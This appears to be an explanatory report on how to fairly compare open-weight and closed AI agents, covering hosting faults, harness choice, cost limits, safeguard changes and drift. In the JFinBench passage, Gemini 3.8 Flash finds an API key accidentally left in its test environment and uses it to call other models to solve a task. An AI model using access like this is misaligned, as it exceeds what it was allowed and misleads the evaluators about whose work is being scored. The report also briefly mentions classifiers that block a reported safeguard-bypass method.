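| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature; a host has to pass this before the other checks |
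| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers, including damage from quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong moments or in an invalid format |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

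The tool-call check replays a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's responses with those of Moonshot's API, according to documentation from EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes a version of the check. The results include an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's tool calls that came where Moonshot's API also made one with the share of the API's calls that the host reproduced. A high F1 score shows agreement with Moonshot's API, but not that calling a tool was the right decision.

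Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to the same models. Its newsletter on the verifier links to its own API as well as to the test. A public ranking of hosts with Moonshot's service as the standard could draw customers away from competitors. But badly run copies also damage the model's reputation, and Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models and helps engine developers fix faults. Hosts and customers can check the results themselves by repeating every test except SWE-Bench, which Moonshot has not released. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

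### The hosted model as a service

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose treating each hosted model as a separate service, defined by eight things:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model version, p the provider hosting it, π the protocol, W the context limit, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the date of measurement. The protocol is the format in which programs exchange requests and answers with the host. The context limit is how much text the model can handle at once. An agent that has to read a long loan file may fail at one host and succeed at another only because their context limits differ.

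Li and colleagues applied this definition to data from the last quarter of 2025. Hosts charged similar prices for popular models, mostly close to the developer's own, but differed widely in speed, context limits and error handling. Some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3 percent at some hosts to nearly 5 percent at others.

The API format can affect scores. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API format and the common format that OpenAI introduced. An evaluator using a router that translates every request into the common format would not see this difference.

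Li and colleagues work for AI Ping, which sells routing between hosts, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their company benefits if customers believe that hosts differ and that choosing well saves money. They estimate that routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8 percent and made another about 90 percent faster, but they did not test whether the answers were equally good. Epoch and Artificial Analysis independently found large differences between hosts, so the case for treating hosts as different services does not depend on Li and colleagues' data. For evaluators, the definition should probably include separate entries for the engine and numerical precision, which it now lacks.

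Routers add another source of variation because consecutive requests may go to different hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used eight models through OpenRouter to label sentences from British election manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 percent of the sentences got the same label every time, even at temperature 0. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts rather than from switching between them. Naming the host is therefore necessary but not enough to make a result repeatable.

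### Is the host serving the model it advertises?

A host can save money by quantizing a model or by answering some requests with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes, which needs only the host's answers and a trusted copy of the model:

1. The auditor gives the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the host, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
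2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It then compares the average similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets:

   difference = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the host's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

4. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the program shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it. The host fails if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

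In a made-up example, two answers from the trusted copy match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the host also match at 30 positions on average, the difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 30) = 0. If they match at only 24, it is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services hosting four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

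Failing a test does not prove fraud, because honest hosts also change the text a model receives. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models the same and added only a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly detected a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and adding a single space was enough to cause this error for three of the five models. Such changes are common in practice, as 44 percent of 75 services on OpenRouter departed from the official template.

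Wang and colleagues therefore look at the model's choice of tools. Their test offers several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records how often the model picks each one. These choices are stable, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the main experiment and wrongly flagged only one of the 15 system-prompt cases. It accepted seven of nine real services, while the test by Gao and colleagues accepted one, but nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right.

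The two tests suit different purposes. For a customer who suspects a swap, tool choices are better evidence of whether the weights are the same. The stricter test's "false" alarms may still be useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether the service will behave like the one in a published test, because a hidden system prompt can change an agent's behaviour without changing the weights.

Swapping the model on only a small share of requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. The threshold allows for a range of legitimate settings, including penalties on repetition. Without that allowance, the model developer's own service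 would have failed the test.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits at each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper or older model answered 10 percent of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was an older version of the same model. In one setting, it never detected Qwen3.6-27B replacing Qwen3.8-27B on 10 percent of the requests, and rarely detected it at 25 percent. An older version is also a tempting substitute because customers are unlikely to notice the change.

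Closed models can have the same problem when a customer buys them from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resold models with the official services and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answers differed statistically from OpenAI's. The study cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the questions asked. Stronger proof would have to come from the host's hardware. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) mentions earlier work that recommends attestation, in which a secure chip confirms what software a machine is running.

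### Where to run the test

Self-hosting keeps the test questions private and gives the evaluator the most control. When Higton and colleagues ran models on their own hardware at temperature 0, every repetition gave the same label. Another laboratory might still get different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the output can also change with the number and type of graphics processors and with how many requests they handle together.

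*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, used OpenRouter for every model. It argues that self-hosting only the open-weight models would skew the comparison, because the closed ones would still carry their providers' default settings. Using OpenRouter makes sense for comparing services as customers buy them, but the defaults still differ, because closed models run with their developers' settings and open-weight models run with settings chosen by third parties. Most of the faults that Epoch found reduce scores, so a ranking of both groups that uses whichever host a router supplies probably understates how well open-weight models perform.

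The developer's own API avoids many of these faults and is a natural reference. But it may include extra components, such as Moonshot's Enforcer, and its score then depends on more than the weights. Epoch AI says such APIs also often have weaker data guarantees than other hosts, which makes them a poor choice for private questions.

The remaining option is to name a host and confirm that it answered. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did this for two open-weight models, running each at two named hosts with automatic switching turned off. It confirmed from the logs which host had answered and reported each host's results separately. This takes more runs than using a single host, but readers can see how much the host matters. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before seeing any results, since an evaluator who tries several and reports the best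 will inflate the score.

An evaluator running a private test of financial agents can combine these methods. It can first run public questions and harmless tool calls on both the developer's API and the intended host. If the results agree, it can send the private tasks to that host alone, or to its own machines if it has checked them the same way. The check should use the same engine, precision and settings as the bank will, because a good score from a different installation may not carry over.

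## Does the agent software around the model favour one side?

Even on a reliable host, an open-weight model's score depends on the harness. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software fixes, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Effects of that size could reverse many rankings. In most tests from 2026, the effects are smaller for strong models, but some open-weight models still do far better in one harness than in another.

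### How a harness can suit one model better than another

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that developers tune their models to some harnesses more than others. Some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's harness, and those attempts counted as failures. The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33 percent in that harness, while its developer reported 57.6 percent with Agentless, a harness that takes the model through fixed steps. Different teams ran the two tests, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

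Prompts can also change how an agent spends its effort. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Three closed models did slightly better with a limit of 5 million tokens per task than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues think this is because the harness reported the remaining tokens at every step, which pushed the models to settle on an answer.

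On long tasks, many harnesses shorten the history to keep it within the model's context limit. *kw-bench* (2026) ran the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four harnesses and had to reconfigure the ones from closed developers. By default, OpenAI's Codex limits unfamiliar models to 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what DeepSeek can handle. Codex also shortens the history through a service that works only with OpenAI's models, so the evaluators turned this off. They also turned off its patch and search tools, because DeepSeek could not call them over the connection they used. DeepSeek therefore ran in a reduced version of Codex.

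MiniMax's M2 model reasons between tool calls and builds on its earlier reasoning, but OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface cannot send that reasoning back to the model with the next request (MiniMax, 2025). In a November 2025 post, MiniMax reported that M2 scored 87 on a version of τ-bench when it kept its earlier reasoning and 64 when it lost it. The loss was only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the effect depends heavily on the task. MiniMax sells its own API and recommends it in the same post. However, closed models can also lose points this way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

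### Investment research with a common set of tools

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 investment-research questions, such as why Intel's revenue had slowed over two years. Finance experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers, such as whether the Intel answer gives the company's 2023 revenue as $54.2 billion. Three language models judge each criterion, and the majority decides. A question's score is the share of its criteria that the answer meets, and the final score is the average over all questions.

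In the main comparison, nine models had the same six tools, including market prices, a calculator and a search of US company filings. The agent software, or harness, is adapted from one that Vals AI developed from its work with Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) in *Finance Agent Benchmark*. In that earlier test, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.1 percent, partly because it tried to extract information from documents that did not exist. The best open-weight models now use such tools much better.

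| Model | Type | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 49.2% | $4.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 46.8% | $3.03 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 46.4% | $0.90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 46.3% | $2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.0% | $2.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 43.5% | $2.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 42.8% | $0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 40.5% | $0.68 |
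| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 30.5% | $1.72 |

Kimi K3 came within 2.8 points of Fable 5 at a 4.5 times lower cost. It produced about 15,800 tokens per question, compared with about 14,100 for Fable 5, so the savings did not come from shorter output. It took 336 seconds on average, about twice as long as Fable 5.

The reasoning settings may have helped Kimi K3. Each model ran at its API's default effort, which was "max" for Kimi K3, "high" for Fable 5 and "medium" for GPT-5.6 Sol. More effort did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, but Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues did not report results for Fable 5 at other settings, so Fable 5's lead might be larger at full effort.

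Three closed models also ran in a simpler harness with only their developers' built-in web search. The six finance tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 20.7 to 43.5 percent and Opus 4.8's from 33.0 to 45.0 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 30.5 percent. Gemini therefore beat GPT-5.5 by about 10 points with web search alone but trailed it by about 13 with the finance tools.

The highest score, 56.0 percent at $1.81 per question, went to a system from Samaya AI, the company that created the benchmark. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, who work there, conclude that the harness affects performance and cost more than the model does. Samaya's result is weak evidence for this because its system also includes custom models and its own index of financial data. The reported cost excludes the index.

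Samaya also has a commercial interest in the result. Its experts wrote more than 4,500 questions in the same way, and the company kept about 4,300 for internal development and future releases. A system developed with the private questions could have an advantage on the published ones. This matters less when comparing Fable 5 with Kimi K3 because, as far as the study shows, neither developer had the private questions.

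### Japanese finance exams with and without tools

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) measured how much tools change the gap between open-weight and closed models. It tested twelve models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The models answered first without tools and then as agents with a terminal and web access.

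Each of the twelve models ran in two common harnesses, Terminus-2 and the deliberately simple mini-SWE-agent. Ten also ran in their developers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code or Kimi Code. The table shows average scores over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Type | Without tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
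| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 79.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 73.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | – |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | Open-weight | 62.5 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 81.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open-weight | 62.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
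| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | 58.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open-weight | 57.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open-weight | 50.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Without tools, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 12.4 points. With tools and each model in its best harness, the gap fell to 4.4 points, as GPT-6 Astra scored 97.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.9.

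Tools help because most of the errors come from missing knowledge, which an agent can look up. For example, Fable 5 failed one accounting question in all three runs without tools, because the rules had changed in March 2026. With tools, it found the current rules in the government's database of laws and answered correctly every time. The open-weight models had more to gain because they lacked more of this knowledge, while the two leading closed models were already close to the maximum score.

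The 4.4-point gap reflects both the tools and the choice of the most favourable harness for each model. All twelve models used Terminus-2, and the gap in that harness was 5.2 points, so adding tools accounts for 7.2 of the 8 points by which the gap shrank. Letting Kimi K3.1 Pro switch to its developer's harness accounts for the other 0.8, which is small enough to be chance variation between runs.

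Choosing the best of several results also tends to inflate scores, because some of the differences are luck. The inflation is greater for models whose results vary widely and for models with more attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash had results from only two harnesses, while the others had three.

With mini-SWE-agent, the gap between open-weight and closed models was 5.3 points, almost the same as with Terminus-2, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was now the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 84.9, behind both DeepSeek and the older Kimi K3. The benchmark is therefore less useful to a firm choosing among open-weight models than to one that only wants to know how far they trail closed models.

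The choice of harness affected open-weight models more than closed ones. The median difference between a model's scores with its best and worst harness was 4.9 points for the nine open-weight models and 1.7 points for the three closed ones. This is probably partly because the closed models scored so close to 100, which left less room for variation.

Some models scored lower in their own developer's harness than in others. Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9 in Kimi Code and 74.7 in mini-SWE-agent. Fable 5 also scored lowest in Claude Code, and its score there, 91.9, was slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro's in Kimi Code. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall with Terminus-2, but would have ranked second if every model had used its developer's harness.

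A faulty test environment can change what a score measures. In an early trial, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left an API key where agents could find it, and an image needed for one tax question was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the key to make 59 calls to other models and asked one of them to solve the problem. A score from that run would have included other models' work, as with the fallbacks in Claude Fable 5. The researchers excluded these runs from their results.

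### One standard harness or each model's best?

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best agents can do. A standard harness prevents a model from scoring higher because its developer built better software around it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) used the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, for all the leading models. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 percent of the tasks at $1.29 each, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4 percent at $0.10 each. The difference in score is three tasks out of 500.

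But a standard harness may fit some models badly. *kw-bench* showed how much evaluators may have to change before an open-weight model will run in a closed developer's harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks, first in Claude Code and then in other harnesses. The average score of the open-weight Kimi K2.7-Code rose by 0.055 in its developer's harness, about three times GPT-5.5's gain of 0.019. Claude Code therefore made Kimi look somewhat weaker, but it did not change the order of the models.

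Testing each model in its best harness gives a score closer to what a skilled customer can achieve. But it can disadvantage a model whose developer has built no harness, or one that evaluators have tried in fewer harnesses. It also rewards evaluators and developers who keep adjusting the harness until the score on that benchmark rises.

Closed developers' harnesses do not reliably favour their own models, so finding the best harness for a model takes testing. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two sets of tasks but scored 7.94 points higher in the open-source OpenHands on another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no consistent winner among three harnesses across seven models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 hard tasks in Claude Code, compared with 37 and 38 in the other two. Closed developers' harnesses may still handle unfamiliar models poorly.

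Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters overall. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point to SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness.

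In *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering problems, the models differed by up to 50 points, while changing the harness moved a given model by a median of 3 points. This seems to contradict the argument by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, but their argument is about models of similar ability, and the 50-point range includes weak models. The leaders were close enough for the harness to change their order. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3 and 50.6 percent depending on the harness, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 48.3. A reader can probably trust a 20-point lead in any reasonable harness, but not a 2-point lead.

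To measure these effects, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose testing every model in every harness and dividing the variation in scores into three parts:

total variation = variation between models + variation between harnesses + interaction

A harness can help some models much more than others. If these differences are small, a ranking from one standard harness should hold in others. In *FrontierFinance*, the difference was large, with the finance tools adding 22.8 points to GPT-5.5's score and nothing to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found that the same harness did not consistently help or hurt models on scientific tasks.

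Testing every combination is expensive, but evaluators can get much of the benefit by reporting two scores per model, one from a standard harness and one from the harness in which it scores highest. Kimi K3, for example, scored 86.1 in Terminus-2 and 91.0 in Kimi Code, so a buyer can see how much the choice of harness could matter. If a model's two scores are close, the buyer can choose a harness for its price or security instead.

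A bank will often use its own harness, so its results may match neither score. In a test by Benchek and colleagues, a harness that imitated a real accounting deployment raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points over a simple one, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points and overtook the open-weight GLM-5.2. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a substantial effect on running time and cost. The harness can also affect how safely an agent behaves, so the bank should repeat its safety tests in the harness it will use.

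### Dollar limits and token limits

Evaluators usually limit the resources an agent can use on a task, and the ranking can depend on the unit they choose for that limit. Benchek and colleagues tested the same models under a token limit and then under dollar limits. Each model's score is the average share of grading criteria it met.

| Limit per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
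| 5 million tokens | 56.4% | 52.6% |
| $1 | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| $50 | 55.2% | 51.9% |

Fable 5 leads under the token limit but falls far behind when each task can cost only $1, because its tokens are expensive. Sugiura and colleagues give list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If 90 percent of the tokens are input, as Benchek and colleagues assumed, the average price is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $14 per million. One dollar then buys about 71,000 tokens, which can run out before the agent has read the files and worked out an answer. Fable 5 scored zero on 38.8 percent of the tasks at this limit.

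The order reverses again at $50. Fable 5 leads by about 3 points, but it spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. Whether that lead is worth the extra $27 per run depends on the cost of a mistake.

Both models are closed, and the dollar-limit test included no open-weight models, but the same calculation suggests that such a limit would often favour them. Kimi K3 costs $4.20 per million tokens with this mix of input and output. A dollar therefore buys about 238,000 tokens, more than three times as many as from Fable 5, though the price alone does not show how well Kimi K3 would use them.

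A token limit can have the opposite effect, because some open-weight models write much more before they answer. In *JFinBench* without tools, Qwen3.8 Flash used 43,200 tokens per question and GPT-6 Astra used 4,800, but Qwen's answers cost 2 cents each and GPT's about 25 cents. Five open-weight models sometimes reached the output limit of 131,072 tokens without giving an answer. A lower limit would have interrupted them more often, even though their tokens are cheap. Token counts are also not directly comparable, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

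Dollar limits are hard to apply to an open-weight model that a firm runs itself, because the cost depends on the hardware and how busy it is. An evaluator can report scores at several budgets instead of one, along with the tokens used and the prices assumed. A bank could then recalculate the cost with its own prices and compare the models at the amount it is willing to spend.

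## How do updates, withdrawals and release dates affect the comparison?

A bank that repeats its tests six months later may be testing a different agent under the same name. With an open-weight model, the bank can keep a copy of the weights and run that same copy for as long as it has suitable hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts this among the benefits of open weights, since no provider can change or retire the copy.

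The developer of a closed model may offer a snapshot, a fixed version with its own name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Two evaluators can test the same snapshot months apart, but once the developer retires it, outsiders can no longer check old results.

Other names are not tied to a version. In the data behind its capability index, Epoch AI identifies one DeepSeek-V3.2 entry as "deepseek-reasoner", which has no version number. If DeepSeek assigns that name to a newer model, every program that uses the name will switch to the new model without a change to its code. An evaluator could still return to V3.2, because its weights are public.

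Versions of a model that share a name can differ considerably. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.96 on Epoch AI's index and the June 2023 version scores 121.80, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. In Epoch's October 2025 data, the March 2025 update of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.8 points higher than the original. These differences are about half the average gap between the leading open-weight and closed models, so a ranking that omits the version can mislead readers.

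The scoring scale can also change between data releases. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 144.16 in the October 2025 data. In the May 2026 data, which gives all of a model's reasoning settings a single score, o3 scored 147.27. An analyst who took one model's score from the old table and its rival's from the new one could create or hide a 3-point gap.

### One name, several services

The service behind a model's name can change even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic changed the safeguards around Claude Fable 5 at least three times in its first two months.

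| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with classifiers that block almost all biology queries | Low strict scores in biology |
| June 11 | A visible safeguard replaces the hidden one for requests about building frontier models | Evaluators can identify affected answers |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access for all users | No new results |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks in coding and debugging |
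| August 7 | A narrower biology classifier takes over | Fewer blocks on everyday biology |

An evaluator who had finished half a benchmark by June 12 had to wait 19 days to run the other half, under different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks one reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

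BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, tested Fable 5 again after its return. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks were routed to another model. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero, and Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9.

That drop is no evidence that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging, because the model must have done about as well as possible on the three tasks it kept. If all 12 tasks counted equally, three perfect answers would give a score of 25.0. (The actual score was 0.9 higher, which suggests that the tasks do not count quite equally.) The blended rule, which credits the fallback's answers, would have given a much higher score. If the fallback had earned 60 percent of the points on the nine diverted tasks, for example, the blended score would have been about 71.

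The test is also small, with only 12 tasks. Even if they were a random sample of debugging work, the true share of diverted tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. A programmer who used Fable 5 in July had good reason to expect frequent blocks, but could not have predicted from this result how many there would be.

Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, ran a larger before-and-after test and found a smaller effect. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 solved 54.8 percent of Mercor's software-engineering tasks after its return, about 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that require diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The score fell by only 2 points on tasks that require connecting software systems.

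The share of tasks that would have to be blocked to explain this drop depends on how blocked tasks are scored. If every blocked task counted as a failure, blocking about 16 percent of tasks would explain the drop. If Claude Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and solved them at its usual rate of 45.3 percent, about 53 percent of tasks would have to be blocked. Both estimates assume that the blocked tasks were of average difficulty.

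Mercor's test of agents on professional-services work is probably the more useful result for a bank. Fable 5 scored 43.6 percent before the suspension and 43.3 percent after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The new classifier had a large effect on agents that debug software but almost none on these office tasks.

The August change went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. Results on a professional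 biology benchmark would therefore probably improve by less than the 85 percent figure suggests.

By August, the fallback was Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a blended score could have changed since June even on a benchmark where the classifiers blocked the same tasks.

Anthropic loosened its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In a test on web-programming tasks by Kryukov and Petrov (2026), Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs and Fable 5.1 solved 58, but they noted that the new model "does security work now". Two versions of a model can have nearly equal averages but differ in the kind of work they will do, so a buyer should also compare results task by task.

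### How to detect drift

Drift is a change over time in how a service behaves while its name stays the same. Evaluators can easily allow for announced changes, but providers don't announce every change. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code and that developers complained the changes made it perform worse.

To detect drift, an evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts, saves the answers, and repeats the run later. But answers vary even when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0, and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. The ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, or about seven different answers in 30 runs, and 0.09 for the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, or about three.

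The study is small, and because it compares two different models, it cannot show that the API caused the extra variation. It also counts a harmless change of wording as a new answer. But it shows why an evaluator should repeat the test several times on the first date, since only a later difference larger than this ordinary variation is evidence of drift. The prompts must also stay identical, because slight rewording raised the two figures to 0.57 and 0.27.

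Suppose a bank's agent passes 180 of 200 test cases in January and 168 in April, a fall from 90 to 84 percent. If the bank treats these as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

A 6-point fall is less than two standard errors, so it could well be chance. But the bank used the same 200 cases both times, so comparing them one by one can give much stronger evidence of drift. Perhaps 15 cases changed from pass to fail and three from fail to pass. If the agent had not changed, both directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

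The bank still has to find out what changed, and it can use a saved open-weight model as a control. If the bank runs that model in the same harness on both dates and its score also falls by about 6 points, the cause is probably the harness or the grader. If only the closed model's score falls, the developer's service is the more likely cause. This control is imperfect because a change to the harness can affect one model more than another. The bank can also use logs of blocked requests and fallbacks to help distinguish a new safeguard from a change in the model itself.

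### Open-weight agents change too

Saved weights stay the same, but the software around them can change. A developer can publish a corrected chat template, and a host can update its inference engine overnight. Such changes caused the large improvements in Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM and in gpt-oss-120b's mathematics score at Azure. To repeat an old test exactly, an evaluator needs the old template, engine and harness as well as the weights.

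Many users deliberately stay with an old version. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly for its speed and partly because nobody could roll it back. A test of a developer's newest open-weight model may therefore be a poor guide to the version that firms use. Old versions also limit what a developer can achieve with a safer release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but existing copies of Kimi K3 are unaffected.

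Benchmarks change as well. Android Developers' *Changelog* records that on July 8, 2026, Google's benchmark for Android programming moved to a new test framework, added Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, and archived several older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can still test gpt-oss-120b in the new framework, but can test Claude Sonnet 4.5 there only while Anthropic continues to offer it.

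Rerunning every old model is expensive, so evaluators often leave some out. When Epoch AI added a rule it calls the "Card ban" to one benchmark, it reran only GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 among the older models. Epoch AI is reasonably confident that the ban would not have affected the others, but warns that old and new scores may not be directly comparable.

### How to calculate the lag

Evaluators often express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On any given date, the current lag is

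lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached the best open-weight score

Raschka (2026) calculated the lag between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Fable 5.1, on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

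The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle". A lag measured on launch day is therefore the lowest in the cycle. If a new open-weight leader came out every 90 days and each began 64 days behind, the average lag over time would be 64 + 90/2 = 109 days.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. The Next Web dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro to October 23, before the weights were public, which gives a lag of only 52 days. This is the right figure for a customer who used Moonshot's service. The 64-day figure is better for someone who needs to run the model privately or alter it, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model until November 4. Sources can also disagree about a model's release date. Interconnects dates the release of GLM-5.2 to June 22, six days later than the US government's evaluators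 do.

Dates for closed models can make a larger difference. Epoch lists o3 as published on December 20, 2024, and the version it tested as released on April 16, 2025. Using the earlier date adds 117 days to any lag measured from o3, which is about equal to Epoch's average lag for 2026.

A withdrawal can also change the measured lag. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same score. But Fable 5 was suspended after three days, and counting from its return on July 1 would reduce Ergo's lag to 153 days. The original date is better for measuring technical progress, and the July date is better for measuring how long customers could use a model of this quality.

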